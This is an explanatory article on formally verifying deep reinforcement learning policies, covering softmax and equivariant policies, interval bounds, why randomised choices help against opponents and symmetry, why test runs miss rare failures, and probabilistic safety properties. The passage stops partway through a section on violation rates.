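# Verifying deep reinforcement learning policies against adversarial environments and symmetry constraints

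## What is a learned policy, and what does it mean to verify one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward over time. The agent's policy is the learned rule that maps what it observes to an action. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. Nobody can tell from the network's thousands of weights what it will do in every situation, which is a safety concern if the agent steers an aircraft. Verifying a policy means trying to prove mathematically that it has some property, for example that a car under its control never hits the car in front.

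### The task and the policy

The usual model of the task is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) defines it by a set of time steps, a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability P(s, a, s′). That probability depends only on s and a, not on the earlier history. The return is the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, which gives later rewards less weight. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state.

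The example throughout is a pendulum. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) train an agent to balance a pole that pivots around one end. The state consists of two numbers, the pole's angle θ from upright and its angular velocity ω. The agent can push left, push right or do nothing, and the agent fails if the pole leaves the range of angles and speeds from which it can still recover. Because θ and ω are real numbers, there are infinitely many states and no table could list an action for each, so the policy is a neural network that computes an action from θ and ω.

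A feed-forward network passes the state through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and applies a simple nonlinear function, most often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each action. A deterministic policy takes the action with the highest logit. A probabilistic policy converts the logits z₁, …, z_k into probabilities with the softmax function,

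p_j = e^(z_j) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_k)),

and draws an action at random with those probabilities.

A toy pendulum policy with two hidden neurons is small enough to work through by hand. θ is positive when the pole leans right, and ω is positive when it swings right. The neurons are h₁ = ReLU(θ + ω) and h₂ = ReLU(−θ − ω). The logits are 2h₁ for pushing left, 2h₂ for pushing right, and −h₁ − h₂ for doing nothing.

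| State (θ, ω) | h₁, h₂ | Logits (left, nothing, right) | Probabilities (left, nothing, right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.2) | 0.5, 0 | 1, −0.5, 0 | 0.63, 0.14, 0.23 |
| (−0.3, −0.2) | 0, 0.5 | 0, −0.5, 1 | 0.23, 0.14, 0.63 |
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

When the pole leans right, the policy mostly pushes left, but with probability 0.23 it pushes the wrong way. A larger network would make that probability smaller but never zero, because softmax uses exponentials, which are always positive. Every softmax policy therefore has some chance of pushing the wrong way, so the claims worth making about one are bounds on probabilities.

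### Symmetry

The first two rows of the table are mirror images. Mirroring the pendulum flips the signs of θ and ω and swaps the two pushes, and the probabilities swap along with them.

In general, a transformation g of states and actions is a symmetry of an MDP if it leaves rewards and transition probabilities unchanged: R(g·s, g·a) = R(s, a) and P(g·s, g·a, g·s′) = P(s, a, s′). van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, use this definition and illustrate it with CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves sideways to keep a pole upright. Write π(s)(a) for the probability that policy π gives to action a in state s. The policy is equivariant under g if

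π(g·s)(g·a) = π(s)(a) for every state s and action a.

For a deterministic policy μ, the condition is μ(g·s) = g·μ(s). Equivariance differs from invariance, where the output does not change at all. The value of a state (the expected return from it) should be invariant, since a pole leaning five degrees to the left is no better or worse off than one leaning five degrees to the right. An invariant policy, however, would push in the same direction whichever way the pole fell. The upright pole at rest is its own mirror image, so an equivariant policy must give both pushes the same probability there, as in the last row of the table.

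The transformation g has to match how each physical quantity behaves under reflection. *Reflex* (Zhen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works out these behaviors. On CartPole, the pole's angle and angular velocity, the cart's velocity and the force on the cart all change sign. Quantities such as time and temperature stay the same. For a walking robot, g must also swap the readings and commands of the left limbs with those of the right.

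Zhen and colleagues show that an MDP with a symmetry has an optimal policy that is equivariant, provided the policy may choose at random, so requiring symmetry does not reduce the best achievable performance. The proof uses the Bellman update, which replaces the value of each state with the best achievable sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state. Mirroring a value function and then updating it gives the same result as updating it first and mirroring it afterwards. The optimal value function is the only one that the update leaves unchanged, and its mirror image is unchanged too, so the two are the same function. The best actions in s therefore correspond to the best actions in g·s, and a policy that divides its probability equally among the best actions is both optimal and equivariant.

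Zhen and colleagues also state the result for deterministic policies, but with an exception. It fails, for example, when a cart and its upright pole are at rest and the agent can only push left or right. This state is its own mirror image and the two pushes are equally good, but a deterministic policy has to pick one, which breaks the symmetry.

Even for probabilistic policies, the theorem guarantees only that some optimal policy is equivariant. It does not imply that every optimal policy is, or that training will find one that is. One of the two algorithms in *Reflex* adds a penalty for asymmetric behaviour, but the penalty's weight shrinks linearly to zero by the end of training, so the finished network may well be slightly asymmetric. van der Pol and colleagues instead tie the network's weights together so that it is equivariant by construction. Networks built without that constraint have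 to be checked for equivariance.

### What counts as a proof

Proving something about a neural network requires a precise statement of the property, which is often hard to write. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, remarks that anyone who could specify exactly which pictures show a dog would hardly need a network to recognise dogs. Narrower properties are easier to specify. Most have the form "for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) lies in a set Y". X might be all the sensor readings within some margin of error around a true position, and it usually has infinitely many members. A verifier looks for either a proof that covers all of them or a counterexample, an x in X whose output falls outside Y.

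In practice, a tool may also run out of time or give up. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports how the annual competition for such tools scores each outcome. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. When two tools disagree, the tool that reported a violation has to produce the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. Running the network is an easy way to check a counterexample, but not a proof that covers infinitely many inputs.

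Testing can only supply counterexamples, and it can miss them even over millions of runs. One example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that issues turn advisories to unmanned aircraft. Engineers compressed its very large rule table into 45 neural networks. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) ran one hundred batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters in which the two aircraft were also closing in altitude. The batches averaged 0.07 collisions each, or about seven in 150 million runs, so a tester who ran only one batch would most likely have seen none. Bak and Tran's method, which works backwards from collision states to the starting positions that lead to them, usually found a collision in under a minute. Simulation did better when both aircraft flew at the same altitude (about 17 collisions per batch), but it still missed the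 cases with more extreme speeds that the backward search found.

Shielding and safe training are two other ways to make a learned agent safe, and both are easy to confuse with verification. A shield overrides the agent at run time. In one version, described by Landers and Doryab, the shield checks before each action whether every state the action could lead to lies inside a set already proven safe, and substitutes a backup action if not. The shield has to run for as long as the agent does, and it needs a backup policy that is itself proven safe. Safe training restricts the learning process, typically by letting the agent explore only in ways known to be harmless. Bacci and Parker instead take a trained policy and check which properties it satisfies, without changing it. This means that they can discover a problem only after training, and that their check doesn't fix it.

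### Sound, complete, and what an interval can prove

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as true. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property it is given. Many practical verifiers give up completeness for speed by over-approximating, which means computing a set that contains every possible output but may also contain impossible ones.

The simplest over-approximation uses intervals. In the toy policy, suppose θ lies in [−0.1, 0.3] and ω in [−0.2, 0.1]. Then θ + ω lies in [−0.3, 0.4]. Because ReLU never decreases, we can apply it to just the two endpoints, which gives [0, 0.4] for h₁. This calculation covers infinitely many states at once, and the resulting interval is exact for this neuron.

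The bounds become loose when neurons combine. By the same steps, h₂ lies in [0, 0.3]. The logit for doing nothing is −h₁ − h₂, so interval arithmetic bounds it by [−0.7, 0]. The true range is [−0.4, 0], because h₁ and h₂ are never positive at the same time: one is positive only when θ + ω is positive, and the other only when it is negative. Interval arithmetic doesn't track how two quantities depend on each other, and Landers and Doryab note that this can inflate the bounds dramatically in a real network.

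The interval verifier computes a lower bound of −0.7 for the logit, so it can prove that the logit is always at least −0.8. The logit is also always at least −0.5, but the computed bound is too loose to prove this, so the verifier returns "unknown". It also returns "unknown" for the claim that the logit is always at least −0.35, which is false because θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.1 give −0.4. The method is sound, meaning that any claim it proves is true, but incomplete, because it can't prove some true claims, such as the −0.5 bound.

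Splitting the problem into two cases fixes the second answer. If θ + ω is at least 0, then h₂ = 0 and the logit lies in [−0.4, 0]. If θ + ω is negative, then h₁ = 0 and the logit lies in [−0.3, 0]. The logit stays above −0.5 in both cases, which proves the property. Verifiers that keep splitting until every case is settled can be complete for ReLU networks, because each ReLU has only two modes, zero or pass-through, and the whole network is a linear function once every ReLU's mode is fixed.

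### One decision or a whole run

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) divides verification questions by how much time they cover. A step-wise question is whether the policy can choose a bad action at a single decision. In the survey's example, a robot that navigates by lidar has an obstacle directly ahead, and it must not choose "forward" for any sensor reading within the noise margin. The answer depends only on the policy's neural network, so a general-purpose network verifier can find it without a model of the robot's surroundings.

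A multi-step question concerns the closed loop, in which each action changes the state and therefore the network's next input. One example is whether a robot starting anywhere in a given set of states can ever reach a collision. Answering such a question requires both the network and a model of the environment.

A policy can pass every step-wise check and still fail the multi-step one. A robot may turn away from an obstacle exactly as the rule requires, but so late that its momentum carries it into the obstacle. Most of the verification work on ACAS Xu has concerned step-wise rules, for instance that the network commands a turn if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran examined the closed loop and found collisions, even though they assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory and an intruder that flies in a straight line. In one case, the networks command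 a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft is too slow to get clear. In a more worrying case, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system orders a turn that brings it back. A policy can also fail a step-wise check but pass the multi-step one, if it chooses badly only in states that it never reaches.

Randomness is another reason the two questions differ. If a policy picks a bad action with probability 0.01 at each step, independently, the chance of at least one bad action over 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. Whether one bad push matters depends on where the pole is at the time and on what the policy does next, so the per-step probability alone is a poor measure of safety. Bacci and Parker therefore define the problem over a run. From every permitted starting state, the probability of reaching a failure state within k steps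 must be at most some threshold, where k is the horizon of the guarantee.

### The cost of exact answers

Bollig proves that an algorithm can decide exactly whether a ReLU network satisfies any property written in linear real arithmetic, a logic of linear inequalities with "and", "or", "not" and quantifiers. The theorem covers the logits but not softmax, whose exponentials need separate treatment.

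Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, a result that both surveys credit to a 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues. All known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case because, as in the toy example, each neuron has two modes, so n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. A single ACAS Xu network has six layers of 50 neurons, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. Checking t decisions in a row is harder still, because it is like checking one network t times as large. Landers and Doryab give the worst case as 2^(t·n).

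These are worst cases. On a small enough set of inputs, most neurons stay in one mode and need no splitting, so tools settle many practical questions about networks of this size. The toy policy, for example, would have needed no splitting if the interval for θ + ω had been [0.1, 0.4]. But NP-hardness means that, unless P = NP, no method is both exact and fast on every network. Verifiers therefore split only where the bounds are too loose, return "unknown" after a time limit, or over-approximate the closed loop as well as the network, for example with an interval Markov decision process, a finite model that gives each transition a range of probabilities. Within a three-hour limit, Bacci and Parker could bound the failure probability over six steps for their pendulum policy, which had two hidden layers of 64 neurons.

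## Why do opponents and symmetry call for random choices, and why is testing them not enough?

Balancing a pole doesn't require chance, even though the pendulum policy pushes at random. Suppose that in some state pushing left gives an expected return of 8 and pushing right gives 5. A policy that pushes left with probability p has an expected return of 8p + 5(1 − p). This is a weighted average of 8 and 5, so it never exceeds 8, and the agent loses nothing by always pushing left. The same argument works in every state, so an agent that observes the full state of a finite MDP and acts alone in it always has a deterministic optimal policy.

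The same goes for safety in the model that Bacci and Parker verify. Its environment responds to each action in only one way, so the agent could always take whichever action postpones failure longest. No probabilistic policy is safer than that. Probabilistic policies are common anyway, partly because random choices let an agent explore during training. But determinism is a disadvantage when an opponent can predict the agent, when the agent can't tell two states apart, and when identical agents have to act differently.

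### An opponent who can predict the agent

In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly choose heads or tails and then reveal their coins. The agent wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. An agent that always shows heads loses every round to an opponent who has noticed. If the agent shows heads with probability p, its expected payoff is 2p − 1 when the opponent shows heads and 1 − 2p when the opponent shows tails. An opponent who knows p picks the side with the lower payoff for the agent, which is −|2p − 1|. This is highest at p = 1/2, where the agent's expected payoff is 0 whatever the opponent does.

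John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 extends this to every finite two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Write u(p, q) for the agent's expected payoff when the agent plays the probabilities p and the opponent plays q. Then

max_p min_q u(p, q) = min_q max_p u(p, q).

On the left side of the equation, the agent commits to its probabilities first and the opponent responds; on the right, the opponent commits first. Both orders give the same number, the value of the game, so the agent loses nothing by publishing its probabilities as long as each draw stays secret. Without random choices, the equation can fail. In matching pennies, a player who commits first to heads or tails always loses, so the left side is −1 and the right side is 1.

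The best probabilities can be uneven. If matching on heads pays 2 instead of 1, the agent does best by showing heads with probability 2/5, which earns it 0.2 per round on average whichever side the opponent shows. It shows heads less often than tails because the opponent has more reason to avoid heads.

Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, applies the same reasoning to agents that learn. A Markov game is an MDP in which the reward and the next state depend on the actions of several players. Every two-player Markov game with opposed goals has a policy that is optimal against the worst possible opponent, but in some games every such policy is probabilistic. In games with alternating turns, such as backgammon, a deterministic policy is enough because each player sees the other's move before answering it.

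Littman tested the idea on a soccer game played on a 4-by-5 grid. The players choose their moves at the same time. A player who tries to enter an occupied square loses the ball to the player standing there, so a defender who can predict the attacker's path can block it forever. Littman trained two policies with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that produces deterministic policies, and two with minimax-Q, a variant whose policies can randomise. He then froze each policy and trained a new challenger to beat it.

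| Algorithm | Training partner | Wins against a random player | Wins against a hand-written player | Wins against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | Random player | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q | Another minimax-Q learner | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning | Random player | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0.0% |
| Q-learning | Another Q-learner | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0.0% |

The policy in the last row has the best results against the first two opponents, yet it never scored in about 1,200 completed games against its challenger. Its earlier results could not have predicted this. The minimax-Q policies did much better against their challengers, but they should have broken even. Littman attributes the shortfall to training that ended before the probabilities had settled. Randomising helps only if the probabilities are right. Trained challengers have since beaten far stronger policies.

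### States that look alike

An agent can need to choose actions at random even when it has no opponent. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives an example with two states that produce the same observation. In state 1, action B gives a reward of R and moves the agent to state 2, while action A gives −R and leaves it in state 1. In state 2 the effects are reversed, so A gives R and moves the agent to state 1, while B gives −R and leaves it in state 2.

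An agent without memory has to treat both states alike. If it always chooses B, it earns R at most once and then stays in state 2, losing R at every step. If it flips a coin at each step, its average reward is zero. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between A and B. At worst, it loses R on the first step, and it earns R at every step after that. With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the expected returns are as follows.

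| Policy | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Sees which state it is in | 10 |
| Alternates A and B, worst case | 8 |
| Flips a coin | 0 |
| Always takes the same action, best case | −8 |

All of these gaps grow in proportion to R, so failing to distinguish just two states can be arbitrarily costly.

A well-known textbook example shows that the best odds again need not be even. An agent starts at the left end of a corridor with three squares and wants to leave at the right end. All three squares look the same, but in the middle one the controls are reversed: "right" moves the agent left and "left" moves it right. An agent that always chooses "right" bounces between the first two squares forever, and one that always chooses "left" never leaves the first. If it chooses "right" with probability p, the expected number of steps works out as

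2(2 − p) / (p(1 − p)).

The minimum is about 11.7 steps, at p = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. At p = 0.95 the agent needs about 44 steps, so a nearly deterministic policy still gets out but takes much longer than a well-mixed one. An agent that could count its steps would leave in three by choosing right, left, right.

### Identical agents that have to act differently

Computer scientists met the same problem in networks of identical processors. Many network tasks need a leader, meaning that one processor records that it is in charge and the others record that they are not. Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that identical processors in a ring cannot reliably elect a leader with a deterministic program.

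Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, summarise her argument with a ring of four processors. Opposite processors start in the same state, run the same program and receive the same messages, so they move to the same next state at every step. If one ever declares itself leader, the one opposite does too. More memory doesn't help, because the two memories always have the same contents.

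Itai and Rodeh get around this by giving each processor its own source of random numbers. Their algorithm runs in phases and assumes that the processors know the size of the ring. All processors start active. In each phase, every active processor volunteers with probability 1/a, where a is the number of active processors. Each volunteer sends a message around the ring so that every processor can count the volunteers. A single volunteer becomes leader. If there are several, only they stay active for the next phase, and if there are none, the phase repeats. The expected number of phases is 2 for a pair of processors and approaches about 2.44 for large rings. No fixed number of phases is certain to be enough, so the guarantee is still probabilistic.

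### What the cases have in common

Much of this follows from the equivariance condition, π(g·s)(g·a) = π(s)(a). Suppose that the transformation g leaves the state unchanged, so that g·s = s. Substituting s for g·s gives

π(s)(g·a) = π(s)(a).

The policy must give a and g·a the same probability. If they are different actions, neither can have a probability above 1/2, so the policy can be deterministic in s only by choosing an action that g also leaves unchanged. More generally, if applying g repeatedly to a produces m different actions, each has a probability of at most 1/m.

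An upright pendulum at rest is its own mirror image, and mirroring leaves "do nothing" unchanged, so an equivariant policy can always do nothing in that state. A pendulum that hangs straight down is also its own mirror image, but doing nothing won't swing it up. If that is the task, an equivariant policy has to choose at random whether to push left or right.

The earlier examples fit the same pattern. In matching pennies, swapping heads and tails for both players leaves the game unchanged. In the example of Singh and colleagues, the transformation swaps the two states and the two actions, but the agent's observation stays the same. In both cases, an equivariant policy has to choose the two actions with equal probability. For identical agents, g swaps the agents, and it leaves a joint action unchanged only if all the agents take the same action.

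The policy is still symmetric even though each action it draws favours one side. *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (2024) describes the same situation for neural networks in general. The output of an equivariant function has at least the symmetry of its input, so the function can't return a single asymmetric output for a symmetric input. It can return a symmetric set of asymmetric outputs, from which something else picks one. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking, as opposed to explicit symmetry breaking, where the underlying laws are asymmetric.

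The best policy can be random even without symmetry. The corridor and the version of matching pennies in which heads pays double both lack this kind of symmetry, and the best policy for each is random with uneven odds. An assumed symmetry may also be false in parts of the environment, and the equal probabilities it imposes can then be harmful. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) gives a grid-world example in which a strictly equivariant policy can fail to learn at all.

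### Two robots at a doorway

Suppose two identical robots face each other across a doorway wide enough for one. In each round, each robot independently goes with probability p and otherwise waits. If exactly one goes, it gets through and the problem is over. If both go, they collide. If both wait, they try again.

In any round, both robots go with probability p², exactly one goes with probability 2p(1 − p), and both wait with probability (1 − p)². The encounter therefore ends in a given round with probability 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p². The chance that it ends in a collision is the share of p² in that total:

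p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p).

The expected number of rounds is 1/(2p − p²).

| p | Chance of a collision | Expected rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 5.26 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 50.3 |

Lowering p reduces the risk of a collision but makes the robots wait longer. For small p, halving the risk roughly doubles the wait, and a risk of 1 in 1,000 requires an average wait of about 250 rounds. The risk is zero only at p = 0, when neither robot ever moves. Any pair that can get through therefore has some chance of colliding, so a guarantee that the robots never collide would be false. A useful guarantee has to state a numerical limit, such as "the chance of a collision is at most 0.01".

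The time limit also affects the failure probability. With p = 0.1, the chance of a collision is 0.038 within the first six rounds, compared with 0.053 with no time limit. The first figure is lower because there is a 0.28 probability that both robots are still waiting after six rounds. A low failure probability over a short horizon can therefore partly reflect an agent that hasn't acted yet, rather than a safer one.

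Leader election has a milder trade-off. In a second algorithm by Itai and Rodeh, every processor volunteers with probability q/n, where n is the size of the ring and q is a number the designer picks. Lowering q reduces the number of messages but adds phases. The processors can check the result and start over if it is wrong, so bad luck only delays them, whereas the robots can't undo a collision. If the robots could notice that both had started and back off in time, p = 0.5 would be the best choice and they would need two rounds on average.

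### Can identifiers or memory replace chance?

The robots don't need random choices if each has a serial number. The one with the lower number can go first, and a verifier can then try to prove that they never collide. Itai and Rodeh make the same point about networks, where the processor with the highest identifier can serve as leader. A designer who can rely on identifiers should use them, since a guarantee that the robots never collide is stronger than a probabilistic one and easier to check.

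Unique identifiers aren't always available, however. *Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks* notes that it is unclear how the members of a network could assign them among themselves, and that identifiers can get lost or corrupted. The robots would also have to learn each other's numbers before either one moves. If a manufacturing error gives two robots the same number, the rule always sends both into the doorway. A shared signal such as a traffic light would also work, but safety would then depend on the signal.

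Memory solves a different problem. It helps an agent that can't tell two states apart, as the alternating policy and the three-step route through the corridor show, but it can be hard to learn. Williams and Singh (1998), in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, say that methods for reconstructing the hidden state from past observations are notoriously resource-intensive. Finding the optimal policy without memory is also hard. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites a proof by Littman that this problem is NP-hard.

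Memory alone doesn't make identical agents with identical histories act differently, because their memories are identical too. It also doesn't help much against an opponent who knows the agent's rule and has watched the same history, because that opponent can work out the next action. The agent could follow a long, complicated sequence generated from a secret starting number, but then the secret number serves as the source of randomness, and any guarantee is again a probability over its possible values.

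### What a high average return can hide

Researchers usually judge a trained policy by its mean return over test episodes. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, examined what this average can miss. They studied deterministic controllers for two standard tasks: swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart. The controllers were deep networks, small networks trained to imitate them, and short formulas, which engineers may prefer because people can read them.

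The study used an evolutionary search to look for starting states from which the controller accumulated the largest penalty over a long run, then tried to prove that the bad behaviour was real. If a run seemed to contain a cycle, the program wrote it as a list of states in which each state follows from the one before and the first follows from the last. Numerical simulation gives such a list only approximately, so the cycle might be a product of rounding. The program therefore checked whether a correction step similar to Newton's method brings all nearby lists closer together. If so, a standard theorem guarantees that exactly one true cycle lies within a known distance of the computed one. The program used interval arithmetic throughout, so rounding errors couldn't invalidate the proof.

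Cyranka and colleagues also varied the simulator, using explicit and semi-implicit Euler. Both methods approximate the same equations of motion in small time steps, so a good controller should work with either. The table below gives results for the pendulum. Returns are never positive. The means come from 100 episodes of 200 steps each, and the worst runs last 1,000 steps.

| Controller | Mean return, semi-implicit (used in training) | Mean return, explicit | Worst run found, semi-implicit | Worst run found, explicit |
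|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 | −426 | −401 |
| Network with 10 neurons | −157 | −304 | −927 | −747 |
| Formula from earlier work | −150 | −703 | −874 | −5,391 |

In the simulator used for training, the formula and the deep network have nearly the same mean return. Under explicit Euler, the formula's mean return falls to −703, while the deep network's barely changes. Cyranka and colleagues prove that the formula can then send the pendulum into a cycle that never settles upright. For one of the formulas they constructed themselves, they prove that a cycle exists even in the simulator used for training.

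Symmetry probably explains another of their results. The worst run they list for one of their own formulas has a return of −9,869.6, which is 1,000 times −π². A pendulum that hangs motionless for all 1,000 steps gets exactly this return, so that is very probably what happened. The two formulas of this size that they print are deterministic and mirror-symmetric, so, as derived above, they apply no force when the pendulum hangs straight down at rest. A small nudge would probably free it, because near that point both formulas push in the direction the pendulum is already moving. The proven cycles are more serious because the pendulum can fall into them from a range of starting states.

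The deep networks did much better but still had some bad runs. With the time step halved, the deep network for the cart averaged 761 over 100 episodes with a standard deviation of only 18, which looks very reliable. But the search found a start from which the accumulated penalty was about 396,000. This penalty also counts the speeds of the cart and the pole, and the search switched off the rule that ends an episode when the cart leaves its track, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Cyranka and colleagues couldn't prove the deep network's low scores, because the intervals grew too wide over a long run through a large network. They did prove that this network has mild cycles, in which the pole wobbles slightly around upright.

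They conclude that controllers with more parameters are more robust, but two simple tasks and a handful of controllers are weak evidence for such a general claim. The case against relying on mean return is stronger, because a single controller with a high mean return and a proven bad cycle is enough to show that a high mean doesn't rule out bad cycles.

### How many failure-free runs are enough?

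A tester could instead count failures and ignore the return. Suppose that a policy fails in a fraction ε of runs. The probability that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − ε)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below ε, the tester needs enough clean runs to bring this probability down to 0.05:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 3/ε.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
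|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

Tests often use 100 runs, but 100 runs without a failure only show that the failure rate is probably below 3%. The doorway robots with p = 0.01 would pass such a test about 60% of the time, although they collide in one encounter out of 200. In the ACAS Xu simulations with both aircraft closing in altitude, collisions occurred about once in 21 million runs, so a tester would have needed about 64 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. Showing that a failure rate is probably below one in a billion takes three billion runs without a failure, or about 95 years at one run per second.

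More computing power allows more test runs, but the calculation still bounds only the average failure rate over the starting states the tester samples. If the policy always fails from one start in 100,000, a test of 3,000 runs will probably miss it, but an attacker who can choose the start will find it. The result also applies only to the opponent used in the test. Littman's best Q-learning policy won 99.5% of its games against a random player, and no number of further games against that player would have shown how it would do against the challenger.

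Probabilistic policies make testing harder still. If both the policy and the simulator are deterministic, one run shows what happens from a given start. A probabilistic policy can succeed from that start a thousand times and fail the next time, so every start needs its own 3/ε runs. The property that Bacci and Parker verify has to hold from every permitted start. For the pendulum, checking a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 on a grid of 100 angles and 100 speeds would take about 30 million runs without a failure, and would still miss the states between the grid points.

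## Which properties are worth proving?

Nobody can specify everything a neural network should do, so verifiers check narrower properties. Landers and Doryab note that most are safety properties (nothing bad ever happens) or liveness properties (something good eventually happens). Several of these properties need rewording for a policy that chooses actions at random.

### Avoiding failure and reaching a goal

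The basic safety property limits the probability of failure over a run:

Pr_s(failure within k steps) ≤ p_safe for every permitted starting state s.

Bacci and Parker recursively define the probability of failure within k steps from a state s. It is 1 if s is a failure state, and 0 if s is not a failure state and k is 0. Otherwise it is the average, over the possible next states, of the probability of failure within k − 1 steps.

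Suppose a pole is either steady, tipping or fallen, and the policy pushes the wrong way with probability 0.1. A wrong push makes a steady pole tip and a tipping pole fall, while a correct push keeps a steady pole steady and steadies a tipping one. From steady, the probability of a fall is 0.01 within two steps, 0.019 within three and 0.046 within six. From tipping, it is 0.133 within six steps. With a threshold of 0.05 and a horizon of six steps, the policy passes if every run starts with the pole steady but fails if some runs start with it tipping.

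The result therefore depends on which starting states the designer permits. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2020) pose the problem in two ways. A verifier can look for the highest failure probability over all permitted starts, which is 0.133 here, or for the set of starts that stay below the threshold, which here contains only the steady pole. Their policies are deterministic, and the randomness comes from faulty hardware that sometimes skips an action or executes it twice. The same formula covers randomness in the policy and in the hardware.

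A bound on failure doesn't cover anything after step k, and an agent can often satisfy it by never moving, as the doorway robots could. A goal property rules this out:

Pr_s(reach the goal within k steps, without failing first) ≥ p_goal.

For the doorway robots that go with probability 0.1 in each round, the chance of getting one through within six rounds is 0.68.

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, check properties of both kinds on small games. They write the properties in probabilistic computation tree logic, a formal language for statements about how likely a run is to reach certain states. In a simplified version of the Atari game Freeway, where the agent steers a chicken across a busy road, the chicken gets across with probability 0.7 under their policy, compared with an average of 0.78 over 100 training episodes.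 This goal property has no time limit, so it doesn't measure how long a crossing takes.

### What "never" means for a softmax policy

Setting p_safe to zero means claiming that the agent never fails within k steps. For a softmax policy, whether this is true does not depend on what the agent has learned. In a deterministic environment, the probability of any sequence of actions is a product of positive softmax probabilities, so the failure probability is zero only if no sequence of k available actions leads to failure.

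In the tipping pole example, a policy that pushes the wrong way only once in a thousand steps still has a one-in-a-million chance of failing within two steps. A designer can prove that a policy never fails within k steps if every run starts too far from failure to reach it in that time, or if the dangerous actions are removed before the softmax.

A claim that an agent will probably avoid failure is often false if it sets no time limit. Suppose the environment has finitely many states and the agent has a positive probability of eventually failing from every state it can reach. Then, for some n and c > 0, an agent that has survived so far fails within the next n steps with probability at least c. Its chance of surviving m blocks of n steps is therefore at most (1 − c)^m. This approaches zero as m grows, so the agent eventually fails with probability 1.

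Gross and Spieker studied a model of the game Crazy Climber, where the agent climbs a wall and dodges falling objects. They found that the probability of the agent ever colliding is 0 if it always takes the network's most probable action, but 1 if it samples actions from the same network's probabilities. Without a time limit, a probability of 1 is compatible with a collision after ten steps or after ten million, so it doesn't show that the sampling agent plays badly. But a proof about the agent that takes the most probable action can't replace a proof about the agent that samples. In two other games, both ways of choosing actions gave the same probabilities to the precision reported.

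### Rules for a single decision

A step-wise rule limits what the policy may do in one kind of situation. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2021), in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a drone that must turn left if it has an obstacle close on its right and free space elsewhere. With x for the measured distances and y for the logits, the rule is

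if x_right ≤ 0.07 and every other distance exceeds 0.07, then y_right < y_left.

The 0.07 metres in the rule is the shortest distance at which the drone can still avoid the obstacle by turning away at full speed. A verifier can check the rule without a model of the drone, but whoever wrote the rule needed a model to find this distance.

A lower logit is enough if the drone always takes the action with the highest logit. For a softmax policy, it only makes the wrong turn less likely than the right one. The rule has to become "turn right with probability at most δ". The probability of turning right is at most 1/(1 + e^(y_left − y_right)), so it is enough to prove that

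y_left − y_right ≥ ln((1 − δ)/δ).

For δ = 0.01 the gap must be at least 4.6, and for δ = 0.000001 it must be at least 13.8. This condition is a linear inequality between two logits, so an ordinary network verifier can check it without handling exponentials. The condition may fail even when the rule holds, because other actions also take up some of the probability.

Rules that cover many situations rarely hold in all of them, and a single counterexample doesn't show how widespread the problem is. Corsi and colleagues therefore propose the violation rate:

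violation rate = volume of the inputs that break the rule / volume of all inputs the rule covers.

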